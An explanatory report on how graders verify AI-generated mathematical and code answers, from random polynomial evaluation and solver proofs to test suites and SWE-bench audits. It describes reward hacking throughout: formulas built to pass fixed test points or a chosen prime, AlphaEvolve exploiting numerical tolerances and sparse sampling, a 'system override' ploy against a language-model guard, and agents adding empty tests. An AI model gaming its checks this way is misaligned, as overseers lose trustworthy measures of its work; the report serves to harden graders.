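Even where a canonical form exists, computing it can take too long. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₂₀) has 2²⁰ terms when multiplied out, which is more than a million, but its value at a given point takes only 20 additions and 19 multiplications. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes such evaluations useful for proving that two polynomials are very probably equal. Let P be a non-zero polynomial of total degree d, in any number of variables, and choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a set of N numbers. Then

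Pr[P = 0 at the chosen point] ≤ d/N.

With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the N choices can be roots.

Suppose the answer minus the key is a non-zero polynomial of degree 10, and the grader picks a point at random from a set of a million numbers. The wrong answer passes with probability at most 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. If the grader picks a second point independently and requires the difference to be zero at both, the probability is at most one in ten billion. The test never rejects a correct answer if the arithmetic is exact.

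In training, it is worth checking each output at a second random point. If all of the roughly 5.3 million outputs in R1-Zero's training run had been wrong polynomials whose difference from the correct answer had degree 10, a check at one random point would have accepted up to 53 of them on average, and a check at two points up to 0.0005.

The probability in the lemma comes entirely from the choice of points, which must therefore be independent of the answer. If a grader always uses the points 17, 204 and 950, the formula

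S(n) + (n−17)(n−204)(n−950)

passes every time, just as T passes at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Developers often fix the seed of a random number generator so that they can repeat a run, but then a grader that resets the generator for each answer will use the same points every time. It should draw new points after it has received the answer, from a source that the model can't read or predict, and log them in case somebody wants to repeat the check.

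The model also chooses the degree, so the grader has to calculate d from the answer and reject the test if d/N is too large. This matters particularly when the grader does its arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping only remainders so that the numbers stay small. Fateman describes a program of this type, written by W. A. Martin around 1968, that used random values for the variables. If the prime is 1,000,003, for example, then by Fermat's little theorem n^1000003 − n leaves remainder 0 for every whole number n, so a model could add this short expression to S(n) and pass at every point. The lemma still holds, but its bound is no use because d is as large as N. Adding 1,000,003·n to S(n) would also pass, because the added polynomial is zero modulo that prime. A grader can prevent this by also choosing the prime at random from a large enough range.

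The lemma gives no guarantee for formulas that aren't polynomials. For example, sin πx is zero at every integer, so a grader that tests only integers can't distinguish it from zero, however many it tries. In the SymPy discussion *Equivalence test* (2015), SymPy's founder Ondřej Čertík describes dividing his random integers to get fractions, because testing only integers could miss differences.

### Square roots, cancelled factors and permitted values

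An identity may hold for some values of a variable and fail for others. For real x, √(x²) equals x only if x is at least 0. At x = −3, √(x²) is 3. PossibleZeroQ's manual page gives an example in which the verdict on √(x²) − x depends on the user's assumptions. The expression isn't identically zero for arbitrary complex x, but it is zero if the user specifies that the real part of x is positive.

A grader has to supply this information too, and it can assume too much or too little. If it declares every letter positive so that more formulas simplify, it accepts x where the key is |x|, which is wrong if the question was about all real numbers. If it declares nothing, it may reject correct answers. For example, S(n) + sin πn is a correct formula for the sum of squares, because n is a natural number and the sine is always zero, but it differs from S(n) when n can be any real number.

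Cancelling a factor can also change the permitted values. The fraction (x² − 1)/(x − 1) simplifies to x + 1, but at x = 1 the fraction is undefined while x + 1 is 2. Computer algebra systems normally cancel such factors without recording the exception, because they treat x as a generic quantity. For the sum of squares, a model could answer

n(n+1)(2n+1)(n−1) / (6(n−1)).

Subtracting S(n) and simplifying gives zero, so an algebraic grader accepts the formula. But the formula is undefined at n = 1, where the sum is 1. The four-point test from the beginning of the report accepts T but would reject this formula because of a division by zero. Requiring both checks would catch both formulas, but a different factor could make the formula undefined at n = 1,000 instead, and both checks would accept it. It is more reliable to check the denominator before any cancellation and reject the answer if the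 denominator is zero for a permitted n. A program can always find the whole-number roots of a polynomial with rational coefficients.

### Wrong results and missing proofs

The errors described so far would occur even in a perfectly written system, but actual systems also report that some nonzero expressions are zero. PossibleZeroQ's manual page describes the function as "a quick but not always accurate test" and gives examples where it fails. One adds 10^−20000 to an expression for zero built from √2 and √3. By default the function returns True, because its numerical approximation can't distinguish the sum from zero. Another subtracts from π an algebraic number that agrees with it to thousands of digits. The difference can't be zero, since π is not algebraic, but PossibleZeroQ may again return True.

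A wrong zero test can spoil calculations that don't look like tests of equality. Take the equation

2 ln 2·x² − ln 4·x² + x − 1 = 0.

Since 2 ln 2 = ln 4, the squared terms cancel and the solution is x = 1. A solver that misses this will apply the quadratic formula and divide by zero. Wolfram Research's *ZeroTest* (1988) documents a failure in LinearSolve, Mathematica's function for solving systems of linear equations. With its automatic zero test, LinearSolve does not detect that a particular matrix is non-singular, and it needs a stronger test to give the correct answer.

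SymPy sometimes fails to recognize that an expression equals zero. Lauer-Baré (2021), in *zero in sympy*, reported three such failures, one involving a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of whole numbers. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are all real, but SymPy did not always return zero for their imaginary parts. This is difficult because the usual formula for cubic equations can express real roots through complex numbers whose imaginary parts cancel. If an answer key contains such roots, a checker could reject a correct answer. These examples from manuals and mailing lists show what kinds of error occur, but not how common they are.

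A user can't normally check the verdict with a second, simpler program. When SymPy simplifies a difference to 0, it returns the 0 without a proof or a record of the rewriting steps, and other computer algebra systems usually do the same. Another program can repeat the calculation but has no proof to check, so the user has to trust all the code that took part in the simplification. The paper *SymPy* (2016) reports over 500 contributors to the system. SymPy's *Writing Tests* makes correctness the top concern and requires tests for all new functionality. This is good engineering, but a simplifier that passes tests on selected expressions can still be wrong on others, just as a formula that holds at selected values of n can fail at other values.

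Someone building a checker can reduce the need to trust a computer algebra system by accepting only polynomials. A short program can then multiply out the brackets and compare coefficients using exact fractions, and a competent reader can check the whole program.

### Rewarding a model when Z3 proves equivalence

Solvers for decidable kinds of formula can give firmer verdicts, and developers can use those verdicts as a reward when training a model. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula about numbers and other data. It returns "satisfiable", usually with the values it found, "unsatisfiable" if it has proved that none exist, or "unknown".

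In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write the condition that inputs must meet to make a program do the most work. The prompt shows this condition for several small input sizes, and the model must write it for a larger one. For one version of the sorting program QuickSort with three inputs a, b and c, the reference condition is a ≤ c, b ≤ c and a ≤ b, so the inputs are already in order.

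The reward program uses Z3 to search for inputs that satisfy the reference but not the model's condition, and then for inputs that satisfy the model's condition but not the reference. If Z3 proves that neither kind exists, the conditions are equivalent. The shorter condition "a ≤ b and b ≤ c" passes because it implies a ≤ c. If the model instead leaves out a ≤ b and writes only "a ≤ c and b ≤ c", every input that satisfies the reference still satisfies the model's condition, so the first search alone would accept it. The second search can return a = 2, b = 1, c = 3, and anyone can check by hand that these values satisfy the model's condition but violate the reference.

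Equivalence is decidable for linear conditions on whole numbers like these, although a solver may still run out of time. It becomes undecidable once conditions can multiply whole-number variables together, because of the same problem that underlies Richardson's theorem. A model can write such products even when the reference contains none, so the reward program still needs a rule for when the solver returns "unknown". Koh and colleagues reward equivalence only if Z3 proves it, which is the safe choice. They also limited input sizes in the test set to 30 so that Z3 could classify every reference task in practice.

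Koh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using GRPO with sixteen outputs per prompt. Each output earned a reward of 0.9 for proved equivalence plus 0.1 for following the required format. On 671 test tasks, the trained model averaged 41.08% over three trials. The instruction-tuned version without this training averaged 9.79%, and OpenAI's larger o4-mini scored 88.43%.

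The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the solver's reward, because Koh and colleagues started training from the base model and report no score for it before training. It is also uncertain how much generalisation the test requires. In the one task they print in full, the condition is the same at all four example sizes, so copying it may well earn full marks at the next size. Z3 checks whether the model's answer is equivalent to a reference condition, which comes from a separate program-analysis tool. If that tool produced a wrong condition, Z3 would correctly prove that a matching answer was equivalent to it, and training would reward the error.

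## Checking an answer without a key, by substitution, witness or certificate

A wrong reference condition would have made the reward program of Koh and colleagues score outputs incorrectly, and every checker that compares outputs with a stored answer has this weakness. For some tasks, a program can test the output directly without a stored answer, so it can grade answers to problems that nobody has solved. Finding the factors of a large number can take years of computing, but multiplying two proposed factors takes a fraction of a second. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), which sets hard research problems with fixed checking programs, calls this difference the "generator-verifier gap".

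A witness is an object, such as a root or a counterexample, that a program can check directly for the required property. A certificate is extra data supplied with an answer so that a simple program can confirm the answer.

### The sum of squares from its defining property

A formula f gives the sum of the first n squares for every natural number n if it meets two conditions:

f(0) = 0 and f(n) − f(n−1) = n².

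To see why, write f(n) as

f(n) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] + [f(2) − f(1)] + … + [f(n) − f(n−1)].

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel (this is called a telescoping sum). By the two conditions, the right-hand side also equals 0 + 1² + 2² + … + n².

S(0) is 0 because S(n) has n as a factor. For the second condition,

S(n) − S(n−1) = n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 − (n−1)n(2n−1)/6
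= (n/6)·[(2n² + 3n + 1) − (2n² − 3n + 1)]
= (n/6)·6n
= n².

A computer algebra system can confirm both conditions exactly by comparing polynomial coefficients. These two short calculations prove the formula for every n. For T(n), the difference is n² + 4(n−1)(n−2)(n−3). The extra term is zero at n = 1, 2 and 3, which is why T passed the four-point test, but it isn't the zero polynomial, so the checker rejects T.

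This method can also accept correct answers that a comparison with the key would reject. For example, S(n) + sin 2πn meets both conditions because sin 2πn has period 1.

Without a key, the task writer can't mistype one, but can still get the conditions wrong. For example, f(n+1) − f(n) = n² looks much like the correct condition but describes the sum of squares up to (n−1)². The checker must also inspect denominators before any cancellation, as it must when subtracting a key.

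### Antiderivatives, differential equations and roots

*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) describes an early use of such checks on a neural network, a transformer trained to integrate functions and solve differential equations. To check a proposed antiderivative, the program differentiated it and compared the result with the original function. Differentiation follows mechanical rules and always succeeds, whereas the standard algorithm for integration takes more than 100 pages to describe. An answer key would be awkward because antiderivatives of the same function can differ by a constant. For example, ½ sin²x, −½ cos²x and −¼ cos 2x are all correct for sin x cos x.

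For differential equations, the program substituted the answer into the equation. One equation was xy′ − y + x = 0, with the reference solution x log(c/x). A model might instead write y = cx − x log x, which describes the same solutions with a different choice of the constant c. Then y′ = c − log x − 1, and

xy′ − y + x = (cx − x log x − x) − (cx − x log x) + x = 0.

Because checking was easy, Lample and Charton could let the model propose many answers and count an equation as solved if any of them passed. Allowing fifty answers instead of one raised the success rate on second-order equations from 43.0% to 81.2%. A user with a new equation can do the same, because the check can pick out a correct answer that nobody knew beforehand.

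On 500 functions, the model found an antiderivative for 98.4% at the first attempt, against 84.0% for Mathematica with a limit of 30 seconds. The comparison favours the model because the test functions came from the same generator as its training data. Another version, trained only on functions that SymPy could integrate, solved only 17.2% of the functions from that generator, even with fifty attempts.

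The final comparison is still a zero test, so a system may fail to recognise a correct antiderivative. The verdict also covers only points where the answer has a derivative. The function

F(x) = (2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3)

has the derivative 1/(2 + cos x) wherever F is defined, but F jumps at x = π. Somebody who uses it to integrate from 0 to 2π gets F(2π) − F(0) = 0, when the correct value is 2π/√3, or about 3.63.

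Numerical checks of an integral accept more answers than symbolic checks do. *Func-JEPA* (2026) describes a neural solver whose answers SymPy confirmed exactly for 91.7% of 300 test functions. For 99.3%, the answer gave the integral from −π to π to within 1%. On 30 harder functions, the figures were 66.7% and 100%, so a grader with a 1% tolerance would have accepted ten answers that SymPy did not confirm. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), in which a model generates new problems, claims exact validity only for integration. For other mathematics, it uses a language model as judge, which can accept subtle errors, according to the paper.

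Substituting a root works in the same way, if the arithmetic is exact. Putting 3 into x² − 5x + 6 gives 0, so 3 is a root. If the question asks for all roots, the checker must also count them, and here 2 and 3 are enough because a quadratic has at most two. With decimals, a value close to zero doesn't prove that there is a root nearby. For example, x² + 10⁻¹² is a trillionth at x = 0 but has no real root. It is better to ask for two fractions at which the polynomial has opposite signs. The fractions 1.41 and 1.42 are a certificate that x² − 2 has a root between them, because its values there are −0.0119 and 0.0164.

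### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two m × m matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the school method takes m³ multiplications, which is a billion for m = 1,000. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much faster test in the 1970s. The checker picks a random column r of m zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and rejects C if they differ. The three matrix-by-column products take 3m² multiplications in total.

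A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has at least one non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The wrong C passes only if Dr is zero, which requires row i of D times r to be zero. If every entry of r except the j-th is fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes this product by the non-zero entry of D, so at most one of the two choices gives zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

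After 20 independent rounds the probability is at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or slightly less than one in a million. For m = 1,000, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the cost of recomputing the product. In a training run as long as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million outputs, up to five wrong products could still pass on average. Another 20 rounds would reduce this to about five in a million. As with random points for polynomials, the checker must draw r after it has received C. It also needs exact arithmetic, since rounding errors can make a correct product fail, and a tolerance added to prevent this would invalidate the bound.

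### Certificates that no solution exists

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values of variables that make a logical formula true. If it finds some, those values are a witness. If it reports that none exist, no single assignment can confirm this, so many solvers also write a proof log. The simplest kind of log lists new clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones, and ends in a contradiction.

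For a formula with the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b", and "not a or not b", the log needs two lines. The first line is the clause "a". To check it, a program assumes that a is false. The formula's first clause then forces b to be true and its second forces b to be false, so a must be true. The second line is the contradiction. With a true, the formula's third clause forces b to be true and its fourth forces b to be false.

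The log checker repeats this one step. It doesn't need the solver's elaborate methods for deciding what to try next, so it can be small enough for a person to read. A bug in the solver can produce a log that fails the check, but it can't make a sound log checker accept a false "unsatisfiable". The user still has to trust the translation of the original question into a formula. Logs can also be very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a SAT proof of a theorem about Pythagorean triples that was about 200 terabytes.

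The same asymmetry exists for linear inequalities. *A minimum witness for the 3/2 configuration-linear-program gap in two-weight graph balancing* (2026) explains that a stored solution proves a system feasible, but its "infeasible" verdicts, on which its exhaustive searches depend, came with no comparable proof. The search uses exact arithmetic because one rounding error could invalidate a claim unnoticed. The paper also compares the results with those of a second solver, but notes that this can't expose errors in the steps that both solvers share.

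Infeasible linear systems have short certificates, namely multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. For x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1, adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 2, which contradicts the third. Multipliers stored with each verdict would be stronger evidence than agreement between two solvers, although a reader would still have to trust the code that generated the inequalities.

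### Counterexamples and checkers written by a model

To disprove a claim of the form "if H then Q", one needs an object that satisfies H and violates Q. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) published 4,707 such claims, each with its own checking program written by a language model.

Zouak and colleagues removed one hypothesis at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems in algebra, number theory and real analysis, which gave 18,262 candidate statements. Some of these are still true because the removed hypothesis was redundant. A teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to judge whether each candidate was well posed and non-trivial, write a Python program to check counterexamples, and propose a counterexample that passed, with up to five retries. It produced programs for 12,376 candidates, and further filtering left 4,707.

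One theorem gives a formula for the simplest polynomial with √a + √b as a root, provided that a, b and ab are not squares. When the condition on a was removed, a trained model proposed a = 1 and b = 2 as a counterexample. The formula gives x⁴ − 6x² + 1, but 1 + √2 is also a root of the simpler x² − 2x − 1. The model writes each proposed counterexample as a line of Python. The checker returns one true-or-false value for each remaining hypothesis and one for whether the conclusion fails, typically in 132 milliseconds.

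Zouak and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate 1,000 of the teacher's counterexamples. They then applied GRPO on 3,506 other claims, using either a dense or a sparse reward. The dense reward gave partial credit for each satisfied hypothesis and penalised answering "none", while the sparse reward did neither. They tested the models on 201 new claims and on 347 true theorems, for which the correct answer is that no counterexample exists.

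| Qwen3-4B | Counterexample found at the first attempt | True theorem recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% |
| After imitation | 34% | 0% |
| After imitation and the dense reward | 49% | 33% |
| After imitation and the sparse reward | 46% | 66% |

The trained models' figures are averages over four runs. Imitation barely helped with counterexamples, and it taught the model to offer one for everything, including true theorems. Reinforcement learning improved both results. Whether reinforcement learning made the model better than the original at recognising true theorems depends on how the answers are graded. The original model often ran out of space before it reached a verdict. A lenient grader that took the last "true" or "false" in the text gave it 86%, against 69% for the model trained with the sparse reward in the same run. The collapse to 0% appears under both grading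 methods.

Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rewards to partial credit. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the dense reward also penalised "none". According to the published formula, the sparse reward gives full credit whenever the conclusion fails, even if the object violates a remaining hypothesis and so isn't a counterexample. The share of such objects rose from about zero before training to 9% after reinforcement learning with the sparse reward and 11% with the dense one. The checker had already calculated all the values needed to exclude them, and the reward should have required every value to be true.

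To find out how often the checkers were wrong, one of the paper's authors judged 177 objects by hand. The checkers had accepted 101 of these, and 99 were valid counterexamples. Of the remaining two, one did not violate the conclusion and one was a malformed field. Of the 76 rejected objects, 74 were invalid. One of the two disputed rejections came from a misleading description of the expected Python format. In the other, the claim was still true, and the model had correctly answered "none". The checkers' verdicts matched the author's in 97.7% of cases.

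Two errors among 101 acceptances are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. According to the paper, no error was traced to an incorrect checking program. That is hard to reconcile with the acceptance of an object that did not violate the conclusion.

These checkers are still exact, because no model takes part in the verdict, but any mistake a model makes in writing the program becomes part of the fixed rule. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that the programs use heuristics and finite simplifications, which they judge to be incomplete in theory but correct on the objects that arise. They also argue that a model's errors are easier to manage when they are fixed in code than when a model judges every answer, because people can audit the code once. This is a real advantage, but their own audit covered verdicts, not code. All 177 verdicts came from the test set, whose checkers had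 never supplied a reward, so the audit can't show whether the model learned to exploit any of the 3,506 checkers that had supplied one.

Of those 3,506 claims, 2,318 have no confirmed counterexample. If such a claim is true, every object rewarded as a counterexample to it is wrong. Some faulty checkers are easy to find, because each claim was made by removing a hypothesis from a true theorem. An object that satisfies all the original hypotheses, including the removed one, can't be a counterexample, so any program that accepts it contains an error.

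### Searching for constructions against an evaluator

A checker that returns a score can also guide a search for new mathematics. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, prompted a language model for variations on a short program that constructs a mathematical object, ran each variation, and kept those with the best scores. It improved the known bounds for cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines instead of a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and needs thousands of samples from the language model instead of millions.

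Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for the best object it could find in a fixed time.

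One task was to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. AlphaEvolve found 112 points, beating the previous record of 110. The check needs only whole-number arithmetic. For each of the 227,920 triples of points, a program compares the squares of the three distances. Anyone can write that program without knowing how AlphaEvolve found the points. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, supported by colourings of networks that can also be checked.

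### Exploited tolerances and exact bounds

Many other problems involve real numbers, and the first evaluators for these were often too lenient. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's checking code. One task asked for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance. The first checker accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many vertices at almost the same spot. If two vertices are 10⁻¹² apart, their distances from any third vertex differ by at most 10⁻¹², which is within a tolerance of 10⁻⁹. Georgiev and colleagues then fixed the polygon's diameter at 1 and divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding the vertices no longer helped. AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equidistant vertices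 for each vertex but none with four.

A related problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Rounding errors can make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch very far away, so the evaluator required every contact to lie within a cube of side 100. An evaluator that contains a language model has further loopholes. In a logic puzzle with three small models as guards, none of AlphaEvolve's programs won the full $110 every time until one told a guard that a "system override" required a truthful answer.

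Georgiev and colleagues also observed cheating where a checker tested only a finite sample of points for a condition that had to hold at every point. Suppose a polynomial must be positive for all x from 0 to 1, and the checker tests only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The checker will accept (x − 0.55)² − 0.001, which is 0.0015 at both 0.5 and 0.6 but −0.001 at 0.55.

Interval arithmetic closes this gap by calculating with ranges of values. If x lies between 0.5 and 0.6, then x − 0.55 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, its square lies between 0 and 0.0025, and the polynomial lies between −0.001 and 0.0015. This range includes negative numbers, so the checker can't accept. It divides the interval, repeats the calculation, and finds that the polynomial is always negative between 0.55 and 0.56. If a checker accepts only when every range is positive, its acceptance proves the condition for all x.

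The endpoints of the ranges must be exact fractions, or the program must round them outwards. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (2026) uses fractions throughout for the numerical part of a proof. To enclose √x, its checker takes a denominator D, finds the largest whole number k that doesn't exceed D√x, and uses the range from k/D to (k+1)/D. With D = 100, this puts √2 between 1.41 and 1.42. The paper rules out sampling as a substitute.

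For a problem about moving a sofa round a corner, Tao reports that the evaluator counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times, including between the listed positions. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues found a sofa with a volume guaranteed to be at least 1.81 and estimated at 1.84. They had estimated the better of two earlier designs at about 1.77.

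Intervals also have drawbacks. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, so the checker may need many subdivisions to confirm something obvious. Overlapping ranges also can't prove that two distances are exactly equal. When an equality matters, it is usually better to restrict the search to objects with exact coordinates. For a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, although this excludes some arrangements.

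### Optimality, general claims and the reasoning behind an answer

The 112 grid points prove that 112 is possible, but they don't rule out 113. A witness can prove that something exists, and a counterexample can refute a claim about all cases, but a failed search for either proves nothing. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best sofa for the ordinary corner. A separate theorem, proved by a human, establishes that no larger sofa exists.

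General formulas pose a similar problem. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the evaluator scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. One program was optimal on all of those grids but unreliable at other sizes, much as T is right at the four tested points. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) accordingly treats AlphaEvolve's constructions as conjectures or sketches and leaves the general proof to mathematicians. For sets containing a line in every direction of a three-dimensional finite space, other AI systems derived a proof for one of AlphaEvolve's constructions and formalised it in Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard to formalise, and Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand.

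A correct object also does not show that the accompanying reasoning is correct. In the tiling problem, some programs worked although AlphaEvolve had not identified the principle behind them. A model can find S(n) by assuming that the answer is a cubic polynomial and fitting it to the values 0, 1, 5 and 14. It may give no reason for that assumption, or a false one, and the two-condition check will still accept the formula because it tests only the formula.

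## Running generated code against tests

A model can also answer the sum-of-squares task with a program that takes n and returns the sum. A grader can run it on a few values of n and compare the results with the expected numbers, without parsing any formula. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe test results as the usual source of reward when developers train models to write code.

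### From a program to a reward

The grader starts the program in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses the program can reach, because generated code can do damage even by accident. It also limits time and memory, since no general method can predict whether a program will finish. It then passes the program an input such as 4, reads the output and compares it with the expected 30. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

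A developer could instead reward the share of tests passed. With tests at n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, S(n) would score 1 and T(n) would score 0.8. If T were the best program in a group of outputs with none correct, GRPO would push the model towards T.

Time limits can cause a grader to reject correct code. A program that correctly sums the first n squares by adding them one at a time needs a trillion steps at n = 10¹², and most graders would stop it. Rejecting it is fair only if the task required speed. The grader should also distinguish a crash in the program, which is a failed test, from a crash in the grader itself, which leaves no verdict.

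Many tasks ask for a change to an existing project instead of a new function. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must write a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. Each task has tests that fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix, plus regression tests that pass both before and after (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The model doesn't see any of these tests, and its patch must pass them all. The tests come from the same code change as the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers adopted.

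### What a pass proves

A program that passes its tests gave the expected outputs on the tested inputs, in one environment, on one run. It may fail the next time if it depends on the clock, on random numbers or on the order in which parallel tasks finish. It may also give a different result under another version of Python. The biggest gap is usually the inputs that the tests leave out. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that changed along with the reference patch, so a model's patch can break other parts of the project unnoticed.

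T(n) passes tests at 0, 1, 2 and 3 even though it differs from S(n). These four tests would be enough if the program were known to compute a polynomial of degree at most 3. The difference between that polynomial and S(n) would also have degree at most 3, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3 cannot be zero at four points. This argument does not apply to T(n), which has degree 4. In general, d + 1 points are enough for polynomials of degree at most d.

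No such bound exists for arbitrary code, because for any finite list of inputs, a program can store the right answers in a table and return 0 for everything else.

Less contrived programs can fail too, even when the formula behind them is right. In Python, the line n*(n+1)*(2*n+1)/6 computes S(n), but the division returns a floating-point number with about 16 significant digits. At n = 1,000,000 the result is 32 too high. Python's whole-number division gives the exact value, but both programs pass a test suite with only small inputs.

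Random tests can show that a program is probably right on most inputs. A program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes k independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is about 5% for ε = 1% and k = 300. After 300 passes, one can therefore be fairly confident that the program is wrong on less than 1% of inputs, as long as the grader drew the test inputs after the program was finished. But a program that fails only on the input 0 would almost certainly pass 300 tests on random integers between 0 and a million, so a good suite also contains deliberately chosen edge cases.

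### Ways to strengthen a test suite

The most direct way to improve the tests is to generate more inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that creates test inputs both with a language model and by altering existing inputs. Its first target was HumanEval, a standard set of exercises in writing short Python functions. Gupta and Joshi report that EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold and that measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

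Each new test input needs an expected output, which usually comes from a reference solution that may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong. They also describe an experiment on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, in which the original tests had accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended test suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of that 15.3% were wrong. A larger suite can therefore remove some false acceptances but add false rejections.

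A property test doesn't need expected outputs. For the sum of squares, the grader can check the defining condition f(n) − f(n−1) = n² at random values of n. But a wrong program can satisfy the condition at almost every input. If a program returns the correct sum for n below 1,000 and the correct sum plus 1 from there on, it violates the condition only at n = 1,000, and random tests up to a million would almost always miss it.

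Comparing outputs with a reference implementation would catch that program almost immediately. The reference can be a slow program, such as a loop that adds the squares one by one, as long as it is plainly right. The grader runs both programs on random inputs and compares the results. In larger projects, differences are harder to interpret, because two correct patches may differ in, say, the order of a list or the wording of an error message.

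In mutation testing, a developer checks a test suite by making small wrong changes to a correct program and counting how many of the altered versions the tests reject. If the four-point suite accepts T, it needs another test. Mutation can also test graders of scientific data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, corrupted correct outputs in 780 ways, for instance by scaling or shuffling them, and ran them through the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. A language model instructed to look for shortcuts found none of these five gaps, so the two methods complement each other.

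Hidden tests prevent a model from fitting its program to the tests or weakening them. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents (models that edit files and run commands) extend a large software framework, has no independent hidden tests. The paper warns that its pass rates are therefore only test-suite pass rates. Its audit of 1,393 runs flagged 17.0% of those by the model Qwen3, mainly for adding tests that proved nothing about the task. During training, even hidden tests influence the model through the reward, so a developer also needs a separate set of tests that is never used to compute reward.

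Developers often ask a language model to write the extra tests, which then need checking. Rajan ran 105 such tests on the reference patches they were supposed to accept, and 65 of the tests (61.9%) failed. Rajan also had a language model judge whether the new tests would reject particular wrong patches. Of the 61 positive judgements that Rajan could check by running the tests, 31 were right. A new test should pass on the reference and fail on the wrong program it targets, and both checks are simple to automate.

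Stronger tests have exposed many wrong patches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers added tests to SWE-bench in 2025 and found 36 under-tested tasks and 345 patches that had wrongly passed. *TestJack* (2026) describes a method that examines each passing patch and writes tests for requirements it may violate. According to Rajan, the method refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which adds formal specifications to SWE-bench tasks, finds that hidden tests miss around a quarter of the defects that a proof covering all inputs would catch.

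### SQL queries on sample databases

Graders of database queries have the same gap. The grader runs the model's SQL query and a reference query on a sample database, and passes the model's query if the two result tables match.

Suppose the task is to add up the squares of all numbers up to 4 in a table. A query that omits the condition "up to 4" adds every square. If the sample table contains only 1, 2, 3 and 4, this faulty query returns 30, the same as the reference query. Adding a row with the number 5 exposes the mistake, because the faulty query then returns 55. A sample with no matching rows is even worse, because every query that returns nothing agrees with the reference.

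Running the generated query and the reference query on several databases with different contents tests the generated query more thoroughly, just as more inputs do for other code. The grader must also decide whether the order of rows and the number of duplicates matter. An SQL database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so a comparison that requires the same order can reject a correct answer. The reference query can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhu and Kang that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks for turning questions into SQL.

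### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. In February 2026 it reported a second audit, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description did not specify.

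In one of these tasks, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. A correct patch that gives the function a different name fails before any test runs. In another task, the tests cover three separate issues, but the description mentions only one.

These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model often failed. Flawed tests will be common among them, because a test that rejects correct patches makes a task look hard. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The audit gives no rate for the 362 tasks outside this group.

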